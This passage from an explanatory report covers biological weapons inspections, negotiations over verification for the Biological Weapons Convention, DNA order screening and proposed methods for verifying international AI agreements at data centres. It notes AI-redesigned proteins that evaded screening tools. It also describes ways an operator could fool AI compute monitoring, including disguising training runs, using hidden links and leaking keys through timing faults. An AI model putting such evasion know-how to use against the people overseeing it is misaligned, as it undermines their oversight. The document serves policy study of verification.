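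The inspectors made a breakthrough by early 1995, when other governments had helped them learn what foreign companies had sold to Iraq. The sales included nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, about 17 tonnes of which were missing. Iraq had bought most of the medium in 1988, and officials said that hospitals needed it for diagnostic tests. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted them two centuries, and growth medium keeps for only a few years. Much of it had also come in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small packages because the powder spoils once opened.

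In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them. The inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam the following year.

Supporters of biological inspections often cite this as proof that they can work, and it is their best evidence. The inspectors exposed a programme that a determined government was hiding, but they had wartime powers that no peacetime treaty would give them. Even with those powers, visiting the plant had not settled the matter. The inspectors also needed foreign sales records, which helped because Iraq had bought growth medium on an enormous scale from companies that kept good accounts. A country that made its own growth medium would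 not have left such records.

The same arithmetic later misled people about whether Iraq still had biological weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed them in 1991, but it had kept few records of this, and inspectors could never account for all the medium. In September 2002 a British government dossier said the missing medium could have produced more than three times as much anthrax as Iraq had admitted making. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no biological weapons. A gap in the accounts of biological material is a reason to ask questions, but it can't show that a stockpile exists.

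### Exchange visits between rivals

In September 1992, after Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret germ weapons programme, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to inspect each other's biological sites. Each side could visit any non-military site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as it respected commercial secrets. Visits to military sites would follow under similar terms.

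American and British teams visited several Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. One of these, at Vigo in Indiana, had been built to make germ weapons during the Second World War, though Pfizer had since used it for antibiotics. After the visits, the Western governments still thought Russia was hiding things, and the Russians said they had suspicions of their own. Pfizer's experience also helped turn the American drug industry against inspections, since a company gains nothing from letting in foreign officials who may accuse it of making weapons.

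The second part, visits to military sites, never happened. The agreement had given visitors excellent access to less important sites but left access to the most important ones to later negotiation. Russia would not open its military biological laboratories, and the three governments could not agree on which military sites to include or what visitors could see there. The talks gradually ended in the mid-1990s.

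When rival governments inspect each other, each can also write up what suits it. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, toured American sites during an earlier exchange in December 1991 and saw no sign of weapons work. Alibek, who later defected to the United States, wrote that officials in Moscow nevertheless wanted a report that weapons work was under way. This is an argument for using international staff, although governments would also have to be willing to believe them.

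### Checking orders for DNA

An international body could monitor what people need to make dangerous microbes, rather than look for the microbes after someone has made them. Researchers who want a particular piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company that manufactures it. The company can compare the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous microbes and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, an employee reviews the order before the company ships it.

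Checking DNA orders reveals more than tracking growth medium, because an order specifies the sequence the customer wants, while medium can feed almost any bacterium. It also doesn't require inspecting the customer's laboratory.

Screening software needs constant updating. In October 2025 researchers reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening tools in computer-based tests. The screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared.

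Screening is still largely voluntary in 2026. King's found legal measures on it in only two of the 27 countries in its 2023 count. In the United States, a 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing it. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory. Without a legal requirement, suppliers that screen are at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks and sometimes delay orders that a competitor without checks would ship the same day.

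SecureDNA screens orders free of charge, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, gives away its screening software. But as Hindustan Times notes, suppliers still have to pay people to connect the software to their ordering systems, assess flagged orders, protect customers' secrets and keep records that an auditor can read. It proposes that India offer small suppliers this help as a public service and have a separate agency check that the screening works.

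Screening DNA orders could make it harder for an individual or a small group to get dangerous DNA. It is weak against a government, which can make its own DNA or grow a natural pathogen, and it would not have exposed Al Hakam.

### How an inspection can do harm

An inspection that finds nothing can leave people worse informed than no inspection if they take it as proof of innocence. Inspectors see one site for a few days, and work on a weapon may be going on elsewhere or may have stopped the week before. The more likely the inspectors were to find a violation if there was one, the more a clean result should reassure people. If other governments think there is a 20% chance that a laboratory is cheating, and an inspection would detect cheating one time in four, a clean result should lower their estimate only to about 16%. Inspectors of a small biological programme might well detect cheating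 less often than that.

Samples can reveal trade secrets. A drug company may have spent years breeding a microbe that produces an antibiotic efficiently, and a swab from its fermenter could contain living cells of that strain. Anyone who obtained those cells could grow the strain, which may be the company's most valuable asset. Managed access, as used in chemical inspections, partly addresses this risk. Inspectors can analyse samples at the site, test only for listed pathogens, and take nothing away. However, these tests will miss a pathogen that isn't on the list.

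Inspectors' records can also be dangerous. A thorough account of a weapons programme would explain how its scientists solved their technical problems, which would help anyone starting another programme. Even an ordinary safety report may describe weak locks or list what each freezer holds. The WHO therefore removes sensitive scientific and security details before it publishes its smallpox reports. When the Security Council closed the UN's Iraq inspectorate in 2007, it ordered strict control over any files that could help someone make weapons. This secrecy is hard to avoid, but it means outsiders have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

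## Negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention

None of these methods is available under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 members and no inspectors. Its members have tried twice to change that. The first attempt ended in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement after about seven years of negotiations. The second began in 2022 and aims mainly to agree on a new round of talks about what verification should involve.

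### Why the treaty has no inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and President Nixon renounced America's biological weapons in November 1969. Most negotiators thought such weapons were too slow and unpredictable to have much military use, so cheating seemed a fairly small danger. They also doubted that inspections of biological facilities were practical, and the Soviet Union was generally unwilling to admit foreign inspectors. An early British draft would at least have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the United States and the Soviet Union left this out of the text they agreed on in 1971. That text allowed a member that suspected a violation to consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

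The negotiators underestimated the danger. Within a few years of signing the treaty, the Soviet Union began a huge secret expansion of its germ weapons programme.

### Reports that nobody checks

In 1986, members agreed to submit yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, to try to reduce suspicion without inspections. The reports cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and factories that make human vaccines. The Soviet Union submitted these reports in the late 1980s while it was still developing germ weapons, so unchecked reports are weak evidence that a country is complying.

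Many members don't report at all. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the convention's meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) that members submitted 106 reports in 2023, the first annual total above 100, and 113 in 2024, when about 60% of members reported. Governments still disagree about whether they are obliged to report. Bhutan told the other members in 2025 that the main obstacle was a lack of resources rather than a lack of political will, and several delegations agreed. More detailed forms would make each report more useful, but fewer members would probably have the resources to complete them.

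Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that 74 of 113 reports were restricted to other member governments. The public can read the other 39, which came from about a fifth of the membership.

The convention's Implementation Support Unit, a handful of UN staff in Geneva, collects the reports and passes them on. A state that finds a suspicious gap in another's report has to raise the matter itself. The unit also organises meetings, trains officials to fill in the forms, and runs a database that matches requests for help with offers. The whole convention costs about $2 million a year to run.

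### The draft protocol

In 1991 the members asked government experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, examined 21 measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, would not require a visit. Others, such as interviews, sampling, medical examinations of staff and continuous monitoring by instruments, would take place on site. In September 1993 the experts concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention, but that none would be enough by itself. According to CBW Events, nobody has studied the technical side of verification thoroughly since then. The experts finished two years before the first complete genome of a bacterium was published.

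Negotiations on a protocol, an additional agreement with legal force, began in 1995. By early 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have created a new organisation with three main tools:

1. **Declarations.** Each member would report every year on its biodefence work, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other work with listed pathogens. Unlike the existing reports, these would be compulsory.
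2. **Visits.** Inspectors would visit some declared sites, chosen at random, to encourage accurate declarations. The visits would be short, and the host would have about two weeks' notice and decide how much the visitors could see. Other visits would help to clear up questions about a declaration or give technical advice.
3. **Investigations.** A member that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation, either of a particular facility or of an area where someone might have used a weapon. The organisation's executive council would vote on whether it went ahead.

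The visits were designed to be much less intrusive than the investigations. They were meant to make governments take their declarations seriously, rather than to find weapons, and to give inspectors some experience of ordinary laboratories before they had to investigate a suspicious one.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft and that further changes to the wording would not help.

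Mahley objected mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats. A government could leave a secret laboratory off its declaration, or remove the evidence before inspectors arrived. Other countries might then trust it more than they should. Supporters, including the European Union, replied that the protocol could still make cheating harder and riskier. A government that cheated would have to keep its false declarations consistent from year to year, explain any oddities to visitors, and risk an investigation. Other countries would also have a regular way to ask questions without making a formal accusation.

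The second American objection was that inspectors might learn companies' secrets. The drug industry had lobbied hard on this point, partly because of Pfizer's experience with Russian visitors. Supporters pointed out that the host would control access during visits, and that chemical companies had accepted inspections since 1997. Several governments had also held practice visits at laboratories and factories, and reported that visitors could do their job without seeing confidential material.

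Mahley also worried that a detailed declaration of biodefence work could help an enemy work out which pathogens the United States was unprepared for. Supporters of the draft replied that it did not ask for such details, and that members could protect sensitive information during a visit. Secrecy is also risky, because other governments may mistake secret biodefence research for weapons work. On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's announcement, *The New York Times* revealed several secret American projects. Officials had built a small germ factory from equipment bought on the open market and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs in either case. They also planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist the American vaccine. The US government considered all this work defensive, but had not mentioned it in its yearly reports.

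The United States was probably right that the protocol would have missed a well-hidden programme. In Iraq, even inspectors with wartime powers needed four years and foreign sales records to get the government to admit it had a weapons programme. This is a good argument against relying on the protocol but a weaker one for rejecting it, since it would at least have provided compulsory declarations, trained inspectors and a right to request investigations. The objection about company secrets was the weakest, because American negotiators had helped to give hosts so much control that some supporters of inspections thought the draft too feeble.

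The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the negotiations. Some delegates wanted to continue without the United States, and CBW Events suggests they could have done so under a different rule. That December the United States also tried to end the group's mandate, and the convention's five-yearly review conference had to adjourn for a year. Members kept meeting but mostly discussed matters other than verification. Two decades later, in *Remarks to the 2021 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*, Jenkins (2021), a senior American official, said that efforts to strengthen the treaty had been "treading water".

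### The working group set up in 2022

Verification returned to the agenda partly because of the war in Ukraine. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. It never proved this, but Arms Control Today (2024) lists the accusations among the events that brought members back to verification. In December 2022, the review conference set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, "including possible legally binding measures".

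The group had 60 days of substantive meetings, spread over four years, to cover seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance;
- developments in science and technology;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national laws and other measures to carry out the convention;
- help for a country that a biological attack has put in danger;
- organisation and money.

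Inspections fall under only one of these topics. Many poorer countries care more about the first topic, because Article X of the convention promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues point out that, without a protocol, each government decides for itself what this promise requires. Some governments think refusing to export laboratory equipment breaks the promise, while exporting countries insist on deciding which sales are safe.

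The 2022 conference also decided to develop two permanent mechanisms. One would arrange scientific cooperation and assistance, with a small steering group and a fund. The other would review new science. A committee of independent experts would do most of the reviewing, and a larger group open to all members would report to governments every year. The two mechanisms are politically linked, so governments are unlikely to adopt one without the other. Neither would inspect anything, though the experts reviewing new science could tell diplomats what inspectors would now need to look for.

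Another working group, open to all members, would take up verification after the next review conference in 2027. Under the proposal, it would meet for 20 days a year and consider which measures would work, what they would cost and whether they should be legally binding. The support unit's first estimate of the group's cost was $600,000 a year, nearly a third of the convention's current budget, and the inspections themselves would cost far more.

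Inspections are therefore a long way off. The new group would report to the review conference due in 2032, and negotiations on an agreement might begin only then. In December 2025, when delegates discussed who should manage the assistance fund, some noted that a new organisation would take at least a decade to set up even if negotiations began immediately. Kazakhstan got the words "international agency for biological security" into the draft, recalling its president's 2020 proposal, but the draft does not create such an agency.

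### Consensus and the remaining disputes

The working group can adopt its report only if no member objects. Most delegations support the general direction, and Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two that have objected in recent sessions. A plan to adopt both mechanisms early, at a special conference in 2025, failed after Russia objected that the group's mandate did not allow it. Members had hoped to finish the report at their December 2025 session, in the convention's fiftieth anniversary year, but they reached only page 21 of the 29-page draft.

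Progress has been faster since then. The agreed share of the text rose from about 60% to 75% during a week in February, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the support unit put the share at 93.5% after another week in August.

That figure makes the deal look closer than it is. It includes passages that delegates have accepted only in informal talks, and on the first day in August several delegations declined to confirm such passages. Even the formally agreed parts are provisional. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that members need not stand by any part unless they accept the whole document. The unfinished 6.5% contains some of the hardest questions.

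One dispute is over the words "legally binding". Some governments argue that verification can't work unless states have a legal duty to accept it, because a state that was cheating would decline a voluntary inspection. Others would combine a binding core with voluntary measures, which governments could start sooner. The 2022 wording, "possible legally binding measures", let both sides put off the argument. China has called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase, and a day before the session ended the Dutch diplomat in charge of the verification talks still listed it as a difficulty.

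Governments also disagreed about which promises to verify. The United States wanted the new group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Others wanted it to cover the whole convention, including the promise of scientific exchange in Article X. A compromise in August settled most of the wording. Rich countries would probably have stopped supporting an inspectorate that also had to rule on whether they were exporting enough laboratory equipment.

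Members still disagree about exports, though they have narrowed the dispute to a few passages. They also have not agreed on whether the new bodies should need consensus for every decision, or how much power to give the annual meeting of members. Several governments complain that consensus has become a veto, and Guthrie observes that some of the governments most insistent on keeping it have used it to block progress. Russia's objections to how observers take part in the annual meetings have reduced each meeting since 2022 to formalities.

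The assistance fund has run into an unexpected problem because the European Union is willing to contribute but is not a member of the convention. In August the United States was the only country to speak against accepting money from non-member donors. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, is optimistic but warned in August that without an agreement the process could "implode". Some delegates wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no article on scientific exchange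 for governments to dispute. If the group agrees, the 2027 review conference must still approve its recommendations, and governments may reopen them there.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats because Washington had resisted verification talks for more than two decades. Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* reports that the Kremlin's spokesman called the idea "brilliant in itself" and wanted to write it into international agreements.

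Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and the government published no plan. Its main follow-up was a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among its questions. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an attendee's account, notes that DiNanno mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it with AI. The other American speakers hardly mentioned verification, and they avoided a question about how anyone would test such a system. The United States also submitted no paper on the idea to the working group that month.

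The US government may also lack the staff to develop it. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the White House biosecurity team has shrunk from about 30 people under President Biden to a small group, some of whom work part-time or are on loan.

In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) argued that diplomats should worry less about technical details and use the speech to draw the United States back into talks. That was reasonable advice in December 2025. American delegates have since taken part in the negotiations, but their positions on binding measures and outside donors have not made an agreement easier to reach.

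AI could still help analyze the information that exists. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes software that would translate the yearly reports, find gaps in them, and compare them with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchases. It might detect that a laboratory had bought equipment for work with very infectious pathogens, or that its scientists had suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

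An analyst would then check each lead, and governments could ask for an explanation through the convention's existing consultations. Most leads would be false alarms. If the software monitored 3,500 laboratories, five of which were hiding weapons work, and flagged 80% of those five and 2% of the rest, it would flag four guilty laboratories and about 70 innocent ones. Analysts could probably handle 74 cases, but nobody should treat a flag as evidence of guilt.

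The system would also raise more questions about countries that publish a lot and report openly than about those that report nothing. Members could reduce this bias by giving the software access to restricted reports, but they would first have to agree on who would run it. Few governments would accept a verdict from an American system whose reasoning they couldn't examine, and a country violating the convention could feed it false information.

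Better software also doesn't help if the important records are missing. Software with access to worldwide sales data could have detected Iraq's huge purchases of growth medium in 1988, but those records belonged to foreign companies. Compulsory declarations of such sales would have done more than AI to expose Iraq's weapons programme, and the convention's members would still have to negotiate a rule requiring them.

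Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year trial that would use only the yearly reports and public data. The measures of success would be whether reports became more complete, how many questions governments resolved, and whether governments found the process fair. The trial would be cheap and would not require a new treaty, but it would not show whether the software could find a hidden weapons programme. Researchers could test that by giving the software the records available in the 1980s and checking whether it identified the Soviet and Iraqi sites, although a model trained on later history would already have the answers in its training data.

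## Inspecting data centres and AI developers

No state has agreed to AI inspections either, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could carry them out. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre did the work it declared, and that this work accounts for everything its chips could have done. They would also have to make sure that nobody is running hidden chips elsewhere, using other methods such as satellite searches and tracing smuggled chips. At a declared site, inspectors would start by counting the chips.

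### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from the institute that later wrote the draft superintelligence treaty, describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. At 72 chips to a cabinet, a site with 100,000 chips has about 1,400 cabinets. Inspectors could seal them and open a random few on each visit, much as the IAEA checks nuclear fuel. Operators replace chips that fail, so the inventory would also have to record what happened to every broken one.

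By counting chips, inspectors can prove only where the chips are. The count reveals little confidential information, although developers treat the amount of computing power they use as a commercial secret. The main difficulty is that inspectors might have to visit many fairly small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together over long-distance links.

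Inspectors could also check a chip's location without a visit, and would learn only roughly where it is. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of the server. A cheat can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. However, the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server and move the real chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before this method could be used.

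### Watching what enters and leaves

Guards and cameras can track people and equipment. Data is harder to track, but inspectors can limit how much of it crosses a boundary. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, one set of corrections takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per correction, while a thousand-word chatbot answer takes up about six kilobytes.

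Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and existing equipment would probably need only small changes.

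That would not be enough to enforce a strict limit, though. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s working alone would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven to eight months. Developers are also finding ways to train models with less communication between chips. And reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text and scoring it, so some of it might work over a link designed for chatbots.

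### Measuring power and heat

A busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one, so power meters show roughly how heavily a data centre's chips are being used. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so inspectors can check the meters by measuring the heat carried away by cooling water. Water that flows through a cabinet at about 2.4 litres per second and warms by 10°C is carrying away 100 kilowatts. If the cabinet's meter shows only 50 kilowatts, either the meter is faulty or someone has bypassed it.

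These measurements reveal few secrets, but they also make it hard to tell what the chips are computing. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that uses power use, temperature and similar data to estimate whether the chips are training a model and how large it is. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be reliable against a government trying to deceive inspectors. An operator could, for instance, run pointless calculations to make training look like something else. The readings would be more useful if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then measure the readings each kind of job normally produces.

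Inspectors can also use power meters for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They add up the computing that the declared jobs needed and compare it with what the chips should have been able to do with the electricity they used. Measurement error limits this method, as it does with plutonium. If the accounts for a site with 100,000 chips are accurate to 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go undetected, which is enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in about six days. Baker and colleagues list predicting how much power a job should use as one of the unsolved problems.

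### Reports from inside the chip

The most direct way to find out what a chip computed is to have the chip record it. Some chips already have the necessary features. "Secure boot" stops a chip from starting up with unapproved software, and "confidential computing" processes data in a protected area and produces a signed statement of which program ran there. A developer could use these to run an agreed safety test on a secret model and give inspectors a result they could trust. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes in general terms how one side can run an agreed program on its private data while the other sees only the result but can verify that the right program ran on the right data.

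Baker and colleagues think on-chip records could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. In theory, they would also expose very little information. But both sides would have to trust the chip, and a hidden back door could let one of them falsify the records or steal the data. Manufacturers designed chips' security features to protect customers against ordinary hackers, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a government with large resources. Countries might have to replace insecure chips, which would be slow and extremely expensive.

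### Monitoring the network cables

Separate monitoring equipment could work with the chips that data centres already have. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes one such design in detail:

1. A splitter copies the light in the fibre-optic cable that connects a group of chips to the outside. The copy goes to a simple device called a network tap.
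2. The tap calculates a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short number that works like a fingerprint: almost any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
3. The operator and the inspectors both keep the hashes. Only the operator keeps the data, or a way of reproducing it exactly.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed auditing room inside the data centre. If the data is missing or produces a different hash, the operator fails the check.
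5. Computers in the room repeat the calculation and compare the answer with the recorded one. They also check whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
6. Only a result in an agreed form leaves the room, and both sides see it.

The operator can't know which records the inspectors will choose, and can't alter any of them afterwards without changing the hash. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so an operator who cheats would have to evade future detection methods as well as present ones.

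If it worked, this system could identify which model produced a particular answer. The hashes reveal almost nothing, but the operator's most valuable secrets would pass through the auditing room. Cankaya expects existing components to suffice for most of the system, and wants it to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth. Training would be harder to monitor than answering questions. Taps would have to cover either the whole training cluster or the very fast links between its chips, and engineers don't yet know whether simple splitters will work at those speeds.

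### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors couldn't repeat all of a data centre's work without another data centre of the same size, so they would check a sample. If a fraction *f* of the records are false and inspectors pick *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
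|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

The total number of records hardly affects these figures, so 300 checks are about as informative at a huge data centre as at a small one. The number of checks needed depends on the rule being enforced. Suppose every record represents the same amount of computing. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work is equivalent to the output of 1,000 chips. Those chips would take 29 days to reach the draft treaty's limit, and 300 checks a month would probably expose the diversion. A more careful cheat might divert only 0.1%, the work of 100 chips, but would then need about 290 days. By then inspectors would have completed nine monthly rounds, which together would have a 93% chance of finding something. Modest sampling might therefore be enough to enforce a limit on training, but it would be unlikely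 to find one dangerous answer among millions.

These figures hold only if the records are complete. If an operator does the forbidden work on chips that no tap covers, or moves data over a hidden radio link, there is no false record to find, and every check will come out clean. Sampling therefore still depends on the chip count, the guards and the power readings. Cankaya also suggests a test in which inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data and then demand pieces of it back at short notice. If the memory is full, there is no room for a hidden model. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over the network can distinguish data in one server from data in the server next to it.

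Re-running the same work can also give slightly different answers, because computers round off numbers and so the order in which they add them matters. For example, if a chip that keeps only four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 1,000, because it rounds away each small number. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. Cankaya argues that an auditing room could reproduce an answer exactly if the operator recorded the chip type, weights, software, the way the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the extra record would be small.

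Inspectors could check training in a similar way. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector could take one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers still need ways to detect data or code designed to pass partial checks like this.

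A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because a software bug or a cosmic ray can also corrupt a result. If one honest record in 10,000 failed in this way, a body that made 300 checks a month at each of 100 sites would get about three false alarms a month. The two sides would have to agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches.

### Proof without an auditing room

Cryptography might eventually make the auditing room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that applies this to AI. A developer publishes a kind of fingerprint of a model's weights. With each answer, it can then include a proof that a model with exactly those weights produced it.

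The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a single H100 chip could process about 110 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, compared with about nine seconds for FlashProve.

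Producing a proof still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. That is far too much for every request, but proving a random one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total chip time. A more serious problem is that FlashProve covers a special version of the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same answer to the same question. A developer would have to serve that version to everyone, or the proofs might not match the answers that people received. The prototype also handles only short exchanges, and it hides the model's weights but not its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. It proves nothing about training, so a developer could prove that every answer came from an approved model while training a forbidden one on other chips.

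### Keeping the weights away from inspectors

Developers worry that an inspection could leak their model weights to a rival. The designs described above therefore try to keep all sensitive data inside the building. A slow external link would help, since copying 800 gigabytes at one megabit a second would take 74 days.

Even a system that sends out only hashes and verdicts can leak information. A dishonest device might signal to someone outside by varying the timing of its messages or by deliberately producing faults, each of which passes one bit. Nobody could smuggle out the trillions of bits in a weights file this way, but an encryption key may have only 256. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate any device that exceeds it.

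Better security would benefit developers and also make the inspectors' job easier. Scher and Thiergart point out that if a model's weights can't leave a data centre, inspectors can monitor every copy of the model by watching that data centre closely. This would no longer work if somebody published or stole the weights.

It is harder to decide whose computers should handle the secrets. An American developer would not want a Chinese computer to process its weights, and Chinese inspectors would not believe a result from an American one. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building a chip that both countries trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the traces of other elements it adds to the silicon, without changing the circuit's layout. Even an electron microscope would probably miss this. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three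 decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Cankaya proposes instead that the operator's side, the inspectors' side and a third party each install their own computers in the auditing room. All the computers receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless their results match. The two sides need to inspect only simple parts together, such as the splitters, which are strands of glass fused side by side. A trusted but slow computer can give heavy calculations to a fast, untrusted chip, as long as it withholds the expected answer, which the chip could use to fake a match.

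*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from July 2025, instead proposes a special data centre that both sides have checked. One shared site would be easier to guard than an auditing room in every data centre, but the secret data, or an encrypted copy, would have to be sent there, which developers and governments might find harder to accept.

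### How close this is to working

Engineers have started to build parts of these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes two projects from 2026. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips, using a method for re-running AI answers that tolerates small differences. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing ways to monitor racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is the right kind of trial, because a system that works when nobody is trying to defeat it could still fail against a government. The paper gives no results from either project.

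Four studies differ on how much inspectors could do before this work is finished. The newest, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), was written jointly by Chinese and Western researchers. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Outside evaluators would presumably fall under oversight, FlashProve under proof, and network taps under infrastructure.

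| Study | What could start soon | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Visits, chip counts, cameras and interviews | Most of the technical methods, which need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work | Monitoring on or beside the chips, which states could probably evade for now |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Agreements to pool AI resources | Rules on computing in data centres, verifiable after about five years of serious effort |
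| Shih and colleagues (2026) | Depends on the method | Research and testing, with officials and companies, to find arrangements both countries accept |

The clearest disagreement is over whether states could verify rules for data centres. Harack and colleagues say they could not do so today, while Scher and Thiergart think verifying many AI agreements is probably feasible even if states need it very soon. They differ largely because they make different political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement, so inspectors can often make up for missing technology by inspecting sites in person. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, including that a treaty must also cover secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies, which inspectors could not simply walk in and look at. How soon an inspectorate could start therefore depends partly on how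 much the US and Chinese governments would let foreigners see.

All four studies expect at least some methods to need more research, but some of the teams overlap. Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the study by Baker and colleagues.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with a partial system that already has the legal authority to expand, so that governments can close the gaps quickly once they want to. This seems sensible for AI, since chip counts and interviews could begin years before anyone has finished testing the network taps. But a partial system could give false confidence if governments forgot how much it would miss.

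### Inspecting the developer

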